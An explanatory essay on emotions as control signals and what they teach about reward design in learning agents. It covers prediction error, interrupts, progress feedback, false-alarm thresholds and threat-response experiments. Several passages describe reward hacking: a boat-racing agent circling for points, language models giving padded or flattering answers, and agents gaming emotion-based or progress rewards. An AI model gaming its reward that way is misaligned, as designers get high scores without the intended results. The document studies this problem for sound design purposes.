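# Emotions as Control Signals and What They Teach About Reward Design

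## Reward, value and emotion in a learning agent

The theory that emotions are control signals holds that fear, anger, joy and other emotions evolved because they change what an animal does. Fear of a hawk stops a mouse from feeding, puts escape ahead of every other goal and leaves the mouse warier of that patch of field the next day. Many psychologists and neuroscientists accept some version of this theory. It interests people who design artificial intelligence because an artificial agent also has little time, partial knowledge, several things to look after and only a rough signal of how well it is doing. The practical questions, which don't depend on whether a machine can feel, are how to specify what a system should aim for, how to keep it effective over long tasks, and how to stop it from scoring well in ways that nobody intended.

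Researchers have tried for decades to combine emotion with reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) reviewed 52 papers on such combinations in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train large language models, so the same vocabulary applies to animals, simulated robots and chatbots.

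### How the agent learns

A reinforcement learning agent acts in steps. At each step it takes an action based on its state, which is the information it has about its situation. It then enters a new state and receives a reward, a single number that can be positive, negative or zero. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. For a robot that fetches parcels in a warehouse, the state might include its position and battery charge, and the reward might be 1 for each parcel it delivers and 0 otherwise.

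Training aims at the total reward over time, which researchers call the return. They usually count later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step of delay and for about 0.35 after ten.

The value function, written V(s), is the agent's estimate of the return that will follow from state s. Value and reward can favor different actions. A robot that turns back to recharge earns no reward on the way, but it is moving toward a state of higher value because a full battery lets it make many deliveries.

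Nobody gives the agent the true values. It learns them from its own errors, and after each step it computes a reward prediction error, δ (delta):

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has just entered, and r is the reward it received on the way. The first two terms are a new estimate of the value of s, and the last term is the old estimate. Suppose the robot is in an aisle with V(s) = 2. It turns a corner, receives no reward, and finds a full rack, a state with V(s′) = 5. Then δ = 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5. The agent multiplies this error by a learning rate and adds the result to its old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, V(s) rises from 2 to 2.25. If the rack had been nearly empty, with V(s′) = 1, the error would have been −1.1 and V(s) would have fallen to 1.89.

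The reward was zero in both cases, but the agent still learned from a change in its prospects. Human feelings follow a similar pattern. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* cites earlier findings that good outcomes feel better, and bad ones worse, when people don't expect them.

### The problem of delayed reward

Many tasks give a reward only at the end. An AI agent that repairs a software fault may take hundreds of actions and then receive 1 if the program works and 0 if it does not. This reward does not indicate which actions mattered. The crudest training methods give every action in a successful attempt the same credit, including mistakes the agent later undid, and every action in a failed attempt the same blame. These errors in credit and blame average out only over a great many attempts. The problem is worse early in training, when nearly every attempt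 scores 0 and the agent has few or no successes to learn from.

A value function helps because it estimates the chance of success at every step. If that estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.2 when the agent deletes a file, the drop counts against the deletion at once, however the attempt ends. But the agent has to learn those estimates from the same rare scores. With the simple rule above and all values starting at zero, the first success changes only the value of the last state before the reward, and each later success extends the change one state further back. Some methods spread each error over several earlier states, but estimates far from the end are still the hardest to get right.

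For language-model agents, *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) describes converting a sparse final outcome into reliable credit for single actions as a central challenge, and warns that value functions trained on so little feedback compare neighbouring actions poorly. *FOCUS* (2026) uses extra computation where it expects to reduce the value function's errors most. It restarts the agent from selected intermediate points in a task and corrects the value estimates based on how those continuations turn out. With a 9-billion-parameter model, it scored 55.4 on BrowseComp-Plus, a test of extended search for information, 7.2 points above the best competing method on the same generation budget. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no value function. It blends credit for the whole attempt with credit for the single step, in proportions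 that depend on how improbable the model's own output was at that step, and it beat the methods it was compared with on two standard agent tasks.

Designers can also add rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. The warehouse robot might get a small reward for each metre it moves towards a rack. It will learn faster, but it may also learn to approach the rack, back away and approach again. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes that, in general, each extra reward gives the agent one more thing to exploit.

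### What the designer wants, the reward, and the value

Discussions of AI often confuse three quantities: the outcome the designer wants, the reward the agent receives, and the value the agent has learned to expect. In evolution, fitness corresponds to the outcome the designer wants, and is roughly the number of offspring that survive to breed. An animal cannot observe its own fitness, so it cannot learn from it directly. Instead it has inborn rewards, such as the taste of sugar, which for most of its ancestors accompanied nourishing food. It learns values through experience. A person who knows a bakery, for example, has learned that its sign predicts sweet food, although the sign itself is neither sweet nor nourishing.

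Value can differ from reward, and reward can differ from what the designer wanted. If the bakery has closed, the person's value estimate is too high, and a wasted trip or two will correct it. If the cakes contain a sweetener without calories, the reward doesn't reflect nourishment, and this kind of learning can't correct that however many visits the person makes, because it relies on taste. More training therefore tends to narrow the gap between value and reward, but it can widen the gap between the reward and what the designer wanted.

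Reward hacking belongs to that second gap: the agent gets a high score in a way that the designer did not intend. In *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), OpenAI describes training an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, with the game's score as the reward. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats, without finishing the race. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. The agent had correctly learned that circling earned more points than racing.

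*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines the idea mathematically. It calls the reward that the agent learns from a proxy, and calls the proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true one. In its example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner cares equally about each. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning only the other two, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the kitchen still earns nothing. An incomplete reward can therefore be safe when the robot has a few fixed plans to choose from. But the paper proves that when the comparison covers every possible policy, including those that mix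 actions at random in any proportion, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, apart from trivial cases in which one of the rewards gives every policy the same return.

That test is strict because it covers whatever could go wrong, however unlikely training is to produce it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser test, under which reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy does worse by the true reward than a baseline policy. For a self-driving car, the baseline could be ordinary human driving. The circling boat fails both tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction between a true objective and a proxy to language models, and lists padded or flattering answers among the results of reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) documents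 that the problem persists in current models.

### Emotion, mood, feeling and drive

Defining emotions by their function makes it possible to compare animals with programs. An emotion is then a temporary state that changes what an agent attends to, does and learns, whether or not the agent feels it. A feeling is the conscious experience that may come with that state. A mood lasts longer and reflects many recent events rather than any single one. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* gives the example of an animal that finds more fruit than it expected in one tree after another, and should raise its expectations of the other trees too. A drive is the pressure that comes from a bodily shortfall. Moerland and colleagues write it as the distance between the current level of something, such as blood sugar, and its target. A man who loses his temper with a colleague at ten, stays irritable all afternoon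 and is hungry by five has gone through an emotion, a mood and a drive, though he may have noticed only the hunger.

Specialists differ in how broadly they define emotion. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, defines emotions as states that arise when a reward or punisher arrives, ends or fails to arrive. The end of pain brings relief. The loss of an expected reward brings anger if the person can do something about it and sadness if not. Rolls classes the state of working towards a future reward as motivation, and considers a conditioned reflex, such as freezing at a sound, a poor model of emotion because no goal guides it. *Emotion*, a page from a computational neuroscience textbook, takes a broader view, treating hunger and thirst as serving the same function as emotions and using much of the same brain machinery. It adds that a single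 reward number captures very little of that function.

Researchers have not agreed on a list of emotions either. Moerland and colleagues report that proposed sets of basic emotions contain from 2 to 18 emotions. Some psychologists prefer scales, usually valence (how good or bad a state is) and arousal (how activated the body is), but these scales don't separate anger from disgust well. Others define each emotion by how a person appraises an event, for instance as harmful and somebody's fault. Researchers also dispute whether categories such as fear correspond to natural kinds. In *Artificial Emotion*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found no unified definition of emotion in AI. One drawback of the functional definition is that it includes the freezing that Rolls excludes, so we may learn little about guilt or pride from a result about freezing.

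### Five places where an emotion could act

Moerland and colleagues sorted existing models by the part of the learning process that emotion alters. A modified version of their scheme has five categories: the reward, the value estimate, a bias on actions, the settings for learning and search, and an interrupt.

An emotion that acts on the reward adds to the signal the agent learns from. For example, a woman snaps at a friend and feels guilty, even though nobody reproaches her. Because the guilt is unpleasant, she learns not to snap. Every model of this type that Moerland and colleagues reviewed added the emotional term to the ordinary reward. That makes it a form of reward shaping, with the same danger. An agent rewarded for being in a good state may find ways to enter that state without bringing about what it was supposed to track.

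Dread and hope correspond to the value estimate. Someone who passes the alley where he was once robbed expects the worst before anything has happened. Several models also equate joy with a positive prediction error and distress with a negative one. Under that definition alone, every agent with a value function would already have joy and distress, and engineers would have nothing to borrow from emotion. Other models add new mechanisms. In one, fear of a state depends on the worst value the agent has ever recorded there, so a single disaster keeps the fear high long after an average would have diluted it.

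A bias on actions pushes the agent towards or away from an action regardless of its estimated value. Visitors to a tall tower may know that the glass floor will hold them and want to see the view, yet still be unable to step onto the glass. Psychologists use the term Pavlovian bias for an inborn tendency to approach what predicts good things and to freeze or withdraw from what predicts bad ones, even when this reduces reward. Such a bias can be worth having where a single mistake might be fatal.

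Emotion can adjust an agent's settings, including its learning rate, discount factor, randomness in choice and depth of planning. Similarly, a traveller may check every price and timetable after her bank card fails twice in a strange city, even if she picks restaurants without reading the menu when she is in a good mood at home. Moerland and colleagues describe an agent in which valence determines how far ahead it simulates before acting, and Li and colleagues describe systems in which emotional variables adjust attention, priorities and the depth of search. Theory gives designers little guidance about which emotion should control which setting. For example, two models were inspired by the same neuroscience, but one links fear to the learning rate and the other links it to the discount factor.

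An interrupt stops the current activity so that a more urgent one can take over, as when someone writing an email smells smoke. The textbook agent chooses an action at every step, so it could in principle learn to react to smoke without an interrupt. An interrupt becomes useful when the agent has committed itself to a long plan or cannot reconsider everything at each step. A detector that needs little computation can then check for a few urgent conditions while the rest of the agent continues the task. Some robots already have a crude version that switches them to another behaviour when their frustration level is high.

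Where a designer puts an emotion in an agent matters, because if the emotion is part of the reward, the agent can hack the reward by seeking or avoiding the emotion. An emotion that changes the learning rate or interrupts the agent gives it no extra reward to seek, though it can still fire at a bad moment. Watching animals or people often doesn't show where an emotion acts. A woman who crosses the road to avoid a dog may expect a bite, may want to avoid the unpleasant feeling of fear, or may draw back without weighing anything. One test is to offer her money to walk past the dog. If she was weighing outcomes, a large enough sum should change her mind, whereas a fixed bias would make her avoid the dog even if she lost the money.

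## Theories of emotion as interruption and priority

The idea that emotion acts as an interrupt to thinking goes back to *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967). Herbert Simon, a psychologist and economist who helped found artificial intelligence, was responding to the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Neisser had objected in 1963 that human thinking serves many motives at once and is never entirely separate from feeling, whereas computer programs had a single goal and no feelings. Simon agreed that this described the programs of the time and set out what a designer would have to add to them.

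### Simon's interrupt

Simon's argument begins with attention. He treats the mind as a serial processor, a machine that does one thing at a time, because it can work on only a few items in a tenth of a second, roughly the time of a simple reflex. He also argues that parts of a mind that work in parallel still share one body, and that whatever coordinates them has to work in sequence.

Such a mind can pursue a large goal by splitting it into smaller ones. To reach the 1400 block of a street, a person walks one block, crosses the intersection, and repeats both steps until they arrive. Each step needs a rule for when to stop. Simon gives four: stopping when the goal is reached, when the result is good enough, when time runs out, or when a set of methods has been tried without success. He calls the last two impatience and discouragement, although neither requires any feeling. An AI agent without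 these two rules can keep retrying the same failing command all night.

A system with several goals can manage without emotion by queuing each new goal until the current one ends. Simon notes that this works only if the goals together take up a small part of the available time and each arises early enough. Hunger, for instance, has to start well before starvation, by a margin that depends on how much food the body stores and how long it usually takes to find more.

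The queue does not work when something cannot wait. Simon therefore adds a noticing process that runs continuously alongside the main task, or alternates with it often enough to miss little. When this process detects an urgent condition, it interrupts the main task and starts a response. The condition may be a loud noise, a nearly empty bodily store, or an alarming memory. The response may be as brief as a startle or as elaborate as a trained soldier's drill at the sound of aircraft. Afterwards the person returns to the old task or drops it. Simon suggests that hunger and thirst each grow with the hours since the person last ate or drank, and interrupt when they pass a threshold. The drive with the smaller bodily store generally grows faster.

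Simon identifies emotion with this interrupt mechanism and treats the racing heart and the feeling of alarm as its effects. He grants in a footnote that the word "emotion" covers varied phenomena, and that his theory probably does not explain why music moves people, since the music has not interrupted anything. Neuroscientists have since proposed that the brain chemical noradrenaline carries the interrupt signal, but the argument does not depend on any particular chemistry.

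Practice reduces interruptions. A beginner on a bicycle keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, while an experienced rider has made balance part of the task and rarely needs to stop talking. Emotion should therefore be strongest in unfamiliar situations where time is short. Interruption can also do harm, because a persistent alarm may keep interrupting the response to the original danger and prevent any useful action. A designer who gives an agent an alarm would need to stop the alarm from firing again while the agent deals with the cause.

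A hungry rat searching a maze for food can still learn where it will get a shock, because the shock interrupts its search. Simon also predicted that a hungrier rat would be harder to interrupt and would therefore learn less about anything except food. If the same held for artificial agents, a very strong pull towards one goal would make them learn less about the hazards along the way.

In *Why robots will have emotions*, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher (1981) kept Simon's picture of competing motives, but where he treated emotion as a component with a function, they held that emotions involve the disturbance that one motive causes in processes started by other motives. Sloman (1990) agreed in an online discussion that emotions may emerge from the behaviour a system needs to survive in the real world. In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) call the premises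 of both theories easy to understand, but stress their connection with important constraints on design. If Sloman and Croucher are right, an agent with several goals, limited resources and a way of switching between goals will show emotion-like disturbances even without an emotion module, and its designer has to keep those disturbances from doing damage.

### Emotions that reorganize the whole mind

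Fear often lasts longer than the interruption it causes. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) give the example of someone watching television alone in a house who hears a door open. The fright breaks the person's attention to the screen, and wary vigilance then persists for a while. They conclude that emotion also serves to keep the new priority in place until the person has dealt with it or given up.

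They picture the mind as many specialized processors under a supervisor, with two kinds of signal passing between them. Ordinary messages have content, such as that a door has opened, which the receiver must interpret. An emotion signal has no content and spreads everywhere, as a hormone does. It puts the whole system into one of a few modes, switching some processors on and others off before the supervisor has reasoned about what to do. The signal is fast because it leaves out information, so someone in the anxious mode is ready for danger but still has to find out what the danger is, and people sometimes feel bad without knowing why.

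Oatley and Johnson-Laird propose at least five basic modes. Each begins at a typical turning point in a plan:

| Emotion | What has happened | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Parts of the plan are succeeding | Carry on, with changes where necessary |
| Sadness | A major plan has failed, or its goal has gone | Do nothing, or look for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens the person's safety | Stop, watch closely, or escape |
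| Anger | Something is blocking the plan | Try harder, or attack |
| Disgust | Something tastes foul | Reject it, or withdraw |

A mode is looser than a reflex because it narrows the options to a handful and leaves the person to choose among them. Not every setback causes a change of mode. An experienced programmer finds a mistake, patches it and stays cheerful. A beginner whose program is waiting for input cannot tell what has gone wrong and becomes anxious or hopeless. The program detects no error, because waiting for input is one of its normal states. An AI agent on a long task needs a similar distinction between local and general trouble. One failed command calls for a patch, but the tenth failure of the same kind is a reason to doubt the plan.

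Psychologists call this the communicative theory, partly because emotions also pass between people. One person's anxiety can make others anxious before anyone explains the danger. On this theory, many adult emotions arise at turning points in shared plans, such as when someone breaks a promise.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides reached a similar view by starting from natural selection. If a mind consists of many specialized programs, some of them will conflict. Sleep is useful at night, for example, but not when a predator is near. They argue that an emotion is a higher-level program that resolves such conflicts by switching other programs on and off together. Fear of being followed in the dark sharpens hearing, suppresses hunger, changes which memories come to mind and prepares the legs to run. They also claim that natural selection shaped each emotion to fit a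 situation that recurred over many generations, which Simon's theory does not require. Such coordination would plainly have helped our ancestors, but it is much harder to establish whether selection produced a separate program for each emotion.

### Progress and the division of effort

Emergencies are rare, and a person with several goals more often has to decide which one deserves more work. Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed in 1990 that feelings guide this decision because they reflect how fast the person is progressing toward a goal.

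Their theory uses two feedback loops. The first works like a thermostat, comparing the person's present position with the goal and acting to close the gap. The second compares the speed at which the gap is closing, v, with a standard, v*, which is usually the speed the person expected or intended. In its simplest form:

affect = v − v*

"Affect" here means feeling good or bad. A student who planned to write 500 words a day feels bad after writing 300 and good after writing 700, whether the essay still needs 1,000 words or 10,000. *Difficulties in Monitoring Progress toward Goals* concludes that people can feel good early in a project, when nearly all the work remains, because they have just started making progress.

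*Cybernetic Control Processes and the Self-Regulation of Behavior* identifies two predictions that set the theory apart from others. The first is that avoiding something can produce good feelings as well as bad ones, as when a man running from a dog feels relief because he is getting away. The second is that people who feel good tend to ease off, or coast. *Pushing and Coasting in Dynamic Goal Pursuit* (Fulford, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) traces the reasoning to Simon. By this reasoning, a bad feeling signals that a goal needs higher priority, while a good feeling signals that some effort can be withdrawn from it, which frees attention for anything else that needs it.

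Fulford and colleagues tested the prediction on 24 people, half of whom had bipolar disorder. Each participant chose three goals, such as spending two hours a day on a work project, and rated effort, progress and expected progress three times a day for 21 days. On these five-point scales, each point of progress below expectation was followed by a rise in effort of about 0.25 points, and each point above expectation by a fall of about 0.34. The participants with bipolar disorder reduced their effort less after better-than-expected progress. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, because someone who works unusually hard one morning will probably make unusually good progress and then work less hard in the afternoon, regardless of emotion.

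Experiments deal with this problem better. Thürmer, Scheier and Carver found in *On the mechanics of goal striving* that when people made more progress than needed towards one goal, they later performed worse on it and better on an alternative. In the first of two experiments, positive feedback made people feel better, and the second showed that those feelings helped cause the shift.

This signal closely resembles a learning agent's reward prediction error. Suppose an agent is ten steps from a goal, will receive a reward of 1 on arrival, and has a discount factor of 0.9. Its value estimate is 0.9⁹, or about 0.387. If it moves one step closer, as expected, the prediction error is zero. If it finds a shortcut and moves two steps closer, the error is about +0.043, and if it stays where it is, the error is about −0.039. An agent with a value function therefore already has a measure of progress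 against expectation, and researchers have begun to look for such signals inside language models. Carver and Scheier's theory also uses this measure to shift effort from one goal to another.

If a designer turned the measure into a reward, the agent could hack it. The agent might start many tasks and finish few, because early progress is often quick, or it might lower its standard so that ordinary progress looked excellent. Even an agent that uses the signal only to divide its effort among tasks will reduce that effort too soon if it overestimates how well it is doing.

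Carver and Scheier's theory leaves open how an agent chooses its activities in the first place. The physicist Claudius Gros calls this the time allocation problem in *Emotions as Abstract Evaluation Criteria in Biological and Artificial Intelligences* (2021). He argues that no agent could solve it by calculating the lifelong consequences of every choice, because forecasting gets rapidly harder the further ahead one looks. Emotions avoid this difficulty by providing criteria abstract enough to compare very different activities.

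Gros illustrates the idea with a program that chooses between playing Go, playing chess and chatting. After each activity, it rates the experience for satisfaction, challenge and boredom. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero estimate their chance of winning as they play, so a designer could classify a game as boring if that estimate stayed above 70 percent throughout. A game would count as challenging if the program often had many promising moves. Both tests also work for chess because they don't depend on the rules of Go.

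The agent has a "character", a preferred mix of experiences, and it adjusts how often it picks each activity until its actual mix matches the preferred one, rather than trying to maximize any of these ratings. If chess is challenging 60 percent of the time and chatting is challenging 10 percent of the time, an agent whose preferred mix is 30 percent challenge would play chess on two occasions in five and chat on the other three, since 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3.

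An agent with a target mix has no reason to accumulate satisfaction without limit. But somebody still has to choose the character, and an agent that controlled its moves as well as its schedule could make a dull game challenging by playing badly. Gros offers the scheme as proof that one can program such criteria, and does not claim that it corresponds to particular processes in the brain.

### The price of false alarms

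Any interrupt needs a threshold, and a good threshold may produce many false alarms. Randolph Nesse, a psychiatrist who studies the evolution of disease, named this the smoke detector principle. People put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast because they could die if one failed to go off in a fire.

Let p be the probability that a threat is real, H the harm that acting would avoid, and C the cost of acting. An animal that acts pays C every time and avoids H only when the threat is real, so on average it avoids a harm of pH. Acting pays when

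pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H

If a threat would do 100 units of harm and fleeing does 1, the threshold for fleeing is a 1 percent probability of a threat. At that probability, 100 alarms do 100 units of harm in total and prevent 100, so the animal breaks even with 99 false alarms for every real threat. With slightly stronger evidence, it gains by fleeing. That ratio applies to the weakest cue worth acting on. The animal also flees from stronger cues, so false alarms will make up a smaller share of the total.

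A long run of false alarms is therefore weak evidence that an alarm is badly set. *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* (Trimmer, Paul and colleagues, 2013) cites findings that people who fear spiders are more likely than others to see spiders in pictures that contain none, but are no more accurate overall. A lower threshold for seeing a spider would produce this pattern.

The same formula applies to an AI agent deciding whether to stop and ask before it deletes a file. But the formula assumes that C and H stay the same from one alarm to the next. A person who has answered 99 pointless questions may approve the hundredth without reading it, and then the alarm no longer prevents the harm.

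Trimmer and colleagues extended this reasoning to cases where the animal could gain something by approaching and where delay matters. In their model, an animal that is both hunter and prey meets another animal that is either prey or a predator. It keeps a running total of the evidence as it arrives, which drifts upwards if the other animal is prey and downwards if it is a predator, with random fluctuations. The animal approaches when the total reaches an upper threshold and withdraws when it reaches a lower one. Psychologists call this a drift diffusion model. Moving a threshold closer makes the decision faster but causes more mistakes.

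The payoffs depend on what the stranger is. Write L for the value of the animal's life, measured by its prospects of reproducing:

| The stranger is | Payoff for approaching | Payoff for withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| Prey | L plus the value of the meal, which shrinks with delay | L |
| A predator | 0 | L times the chance of escape, which shrinks with delay |

The best thresholds depend on five quantities: the probability that the stranger is a predator, the speed of predators, the speed of prey, the size of the meal, and L. To make the decision, however, the animal needs only the two thresholds. Trimmer and colleagues convert these into a tendency to approach, x, and a tendency to avoid, y, each between 0 and 1 and each larger when its threshold is closer. They then rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

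valence = (x − y)/√2

arousal = (x + y)/√2

An animal with x = 0.2 and y = 0.8, slow to approach and quick to flee, would have a valence of about −0.42 and an arousal of about 0.71. Valence and arousal, the two scales on which many psychologists place human moods, here summarize five facts about the world.

When predators are likely enough, the best avoidance threshold falls to zero and the animal flees without waiting for evidence. If other animals move slowly, the animal does better by gathering evidence over a wider range of risks. A starving animal should have a more positive valence than a well-fed one in the same situation, because it has less to lose by approaching. This sounds wrong as a description of how hunger feels because valence in this model means readiness to approach. Valence means something else in Carver and Scheier's theory, where an animal that is escaping successfully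 should feel good.

Two dimensions are enough here because the animal has two options and therefore two thresholds. Trimmer and colleagues acknowledge that other decisions may need more, that their model does not separate fear from anger, and that brains may not represent mood this way. The useful idea for a designer is compression, in which an agent estimates its circumstances slowly, stores a short summary, and uses that summary when it has no time to think. Experiments are needed to test whether real moods are summaries of this kind, perhaps of recent prediction errors.

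### Fear and anger as folk categories

Constructionist psychologists question whether words such as "fear" and "anger" name anything that evolved. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, Russell (2003) argues that every emotional event centers on a simpler state of feeling good or bad and energized or drained. People cannot directly observe what causes this state. They may experience it as a mood about nothing in particular or attribute it to a cause, and that attribution can begin an emotional episode.

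Lindquist (2026), in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, develops the objection furthest. Brains probably evolved to regulate the body's energy, and doing this efficiently requires prediction. For example, the brain raises blood pressure before a person stands up so that it still gets enough oxygen. Lindquist suggests that valence and arousal may be by-products of such predictions, and that people feel good when the brain's model fits the world well and bad when it fits poorly. On this view, "anger" names a cluster of predictions about what causes a situation, how the body will react and what to do about it. Children learn these clusters from other people, much as they learn a language.

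Some of the evidence comes from comparing cultures. The Hadza, who live in small groups in Tanzania, describe emotions as fleeting bodily sensations such as pain, tension and changes in temperature, and they attribute a person's actions to the situation rather than the emotion. People in the United States and similar societies associate anger with blocked goals and broken rules, and anger there is linked to inflammation. People in Japan associate anger with a breach in a relationship and a wish to mend it, and researchers have not found the same link to inflammation.

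If Lindquist is right, people who ask what fear evolved to do are wrongly assuming that a word from one language corresponds to a mechanism in the brain, and then inventing a purpose for that mechanism. Oatley and Johnson-Laird's five modes would then reflect how English speakers classify problems with a plan. Even what counts as an emotion is unclear. Lindquist asks whether a decision to move money into a safer fund is distinct from an emotion, since it too can involve feelings, thoughts and actions.

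Two cultures could describe one mechanism differently, but defenders of basic emotions can't easily dismiss what people say, because much of their own evidence comes from asking people to label faces. The results on inflammation go beyond language, though a shared mechanism with different learned triggers and responses could also explain them. The proposal about valence looks weaker, because someone who confidently expects bad news and receives it has a model that fits well but still feels terrible. The theory can avoid this problem only if the brain's predictions also include what the body needs.

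Researchers who study animals have responded by keeping the mechanisms but dropping some of the emotion words. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux writes of survival circuits, which handle defence, feeding and other basic needs in many species, and reserves "fear" for the conscious feeling. David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs treat emotions as functional states of the nervous system with measurable properties. Such a state grows with the strength of the threat, outlasts it, and affects behaviour in other situations. Gros cites studies that found anxiety-like behaviour in flies and something analogous to optimism in the decisions of bumblebees. A fly has no folk concepts, so if it stays jumpy after a danger has passed, at least one lasting control state exists without culture. This is evidence for some kind of defensive state, but not for a list of five emotions, and it has no bearing on guilt or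 pride.

In *Emotions are Recognized Patterns of Cognitive Operations in Closed Control Loops*, Jin (2026) makes a similar compromise, starting from programming. Soar, a program that simulates general problem solving, reaches an impasse when it cannot select its next action. It then opens a separate workspace, searches for an action, and stores the solution as a new rule. Jin suggests that an observer could recognize the impasse as surprise, the search as nervousness and the storing of the rule as relief, though Soar would work equally well without these labels.

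Most of the design lessons hold even if the constructionist objection is right, because they don't require fear to be a natural kind, that is, a category that exists whatever people call it. Interrupts, stopping rules, alarm thresholds and measures of progress are useful because time is short, goals compete and some mistakes do more harm than others. Two other practices do rely on natural kinds: giving an agent separate modules for fear, anger and disgust because evolution gave them to humans, and finding one sign of fear in an agent and assuming the rest. If fear is a natural kind, an agent whose attention narrows under threat may well also become more cautious and learn faster from the threat, but if it is a folk category, researchers must test for each effect separately.

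### What design arguments leave open

Simon's argument shows that a serial mind with urgent needs requires some form of interrupt. It does not show that human emotion is that interrupt, or that every artificial agent needs one. A developer can run a second model that monitors for problems while the first continues the task. The system still needs a rule for which model controls the next action, but that rule need not resemble any mechanism in animals.

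The theories conflict on when to persist and when to give up. Carver and Scheier expect slow progress to increase effort. Oatley and Johnson-Laird expect more effort when something blocks a plan, and possibly none when the plan has failed. In Jin's scheme, the mind tries a set number of new actions, lowers its target if they fail, tries again, and eventually deletes the goal. Each policy suits some tasks, and a designer would have to find the right number of attempts by experiment.

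Such theories are also hard to test by watching behaviour. Simon notes that as people grow up, they learn more social cues that can interrupt them, and also learn to anticipate those cues. The first change should make social life more emotional and the second less, so his theory gives no definite prediction about how emotional it becomes with age. People can easily think of a use for almost any emotion after the fact, but a plausible use is not evidence that selection favoured the emotion for it.

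Under natural selection, harms and benefits are measured by their effect on fitness, so a threshold that is right by that measure could leave an animal frightened for much of its life. An engineer who borrows the smoke detector rule has to decide what counts as harm and how much each kind matters, which is the original problem of specifying a reward.

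## Experiments on threat, surprise and fixed responses

A rat usually freezes when it notices a cat at a distance, but jumps, runs or fights when the cat is about to bite. In 1988 the psychologists Fanselow and Lester arranged these responses along a scale of predatory imminence. *Investigation of human defence responses in a virtual reality environment* (2026) explains that the scale runs from complete safety to the point where the predator eats its prey. In the pre-encounter phase, an animal has left its shelter but has not detected a predator, and it may change its route or the timing of its meals. When it detects a predator, it enters the post-encounter phase, in which keeping still makes it harder to find. In the circa-strike phase, the predator is about to make contact, and only escape or fighting can help.

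The imminence of a threat depends on time and probability as well as distance. A lion a metre away behind glass is less imminent than a loose one across a field. If Fanselow and Lester are right, an animal needs only a rough estimate of imminence to choose among a few inborn responses.

### People chased by a virtual predator

In 2007 Dean Mobbs and colleagues tested whether people change their responses in a similar way. Volunteers in a brain scanner tried to escape a virtual predator that chased them through a two-dimensional maze and could give them painful electric shocks if it caught them. The review *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward* (2025) describes the results. While the predator was far away, people reported little distress, and parts of the prefrontal cortex and amygdala that help regulate distress and avoid harm were active.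 As it closed in, prefrontal activity fell and activity rose in the periaqueductal gray, a midbrain region associated with panic. In a follow-up study, people made more movement errors when harm was imminent, and the predator caught them as a result.

A fast, crude system taking over from a slower one that plans would produce errors like those. But steering is also harder when a pursuer is close, so the errors alone don't prove that such a switch happened. A later scanning study, *Endogenous opioid system modulates proximal and distal threat signals* (2025), supports only half of the pattern. Activity in the brainstem, insula and cingulate cortex rose as a threat approached, but no region became more active as it moved away. Perhaps the prefrontal cortex contributes when a threat is distant only if the person can plan an escape.

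In *Neural Bases of Affect-Based Impulsivity*, Schreiber and Hallquist (2026) review the literature and conclude that people tend to avoid a threat passively when it seems distant and uncontrollable, and to act against it when it seems close and controllable. A designer could build a similar switch into a delivery drone, which might plan its route carefully with half its battery left but simply land at 3 percent.

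### Noradrenaline as an interrupt

Peter Dayan and Angela Yu proposed in 2006 that the brain responds to events that come without warning with a burst of noradrenaline, which a small brainstem nucleus called the locus coeruleus releases across most of the brain. If they are right, this burst physically carries Simon's interrupt. Dayan and Yu compared it to the interrupts that a timer or a keyboard sends to a computer. In their account, the burst signals an unexpected change within a task, such as a traffic light turning red sooner than usual. Earlier work had linked noradrenaline to discovering that the task itself had changed.

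Pupils tend to widen when the locus coeruleus fires, so researchers use pupil size as an indirect measure of its activity. In *Pupil-linked phasic arousal evoked by violation but not emergence of regularity* (2019), people heard rapid sequences of sounds that either broke a regular pattern or settled into one. Their pupils widened only when a pattern broke, even though the sounds had no bearing on what they were doing. Both are changes, but only the break shows that the listener's predictions were wrong. MIT News reported in 2022 that noradrenaline helps the brain learn from surprising outcomes in mice.

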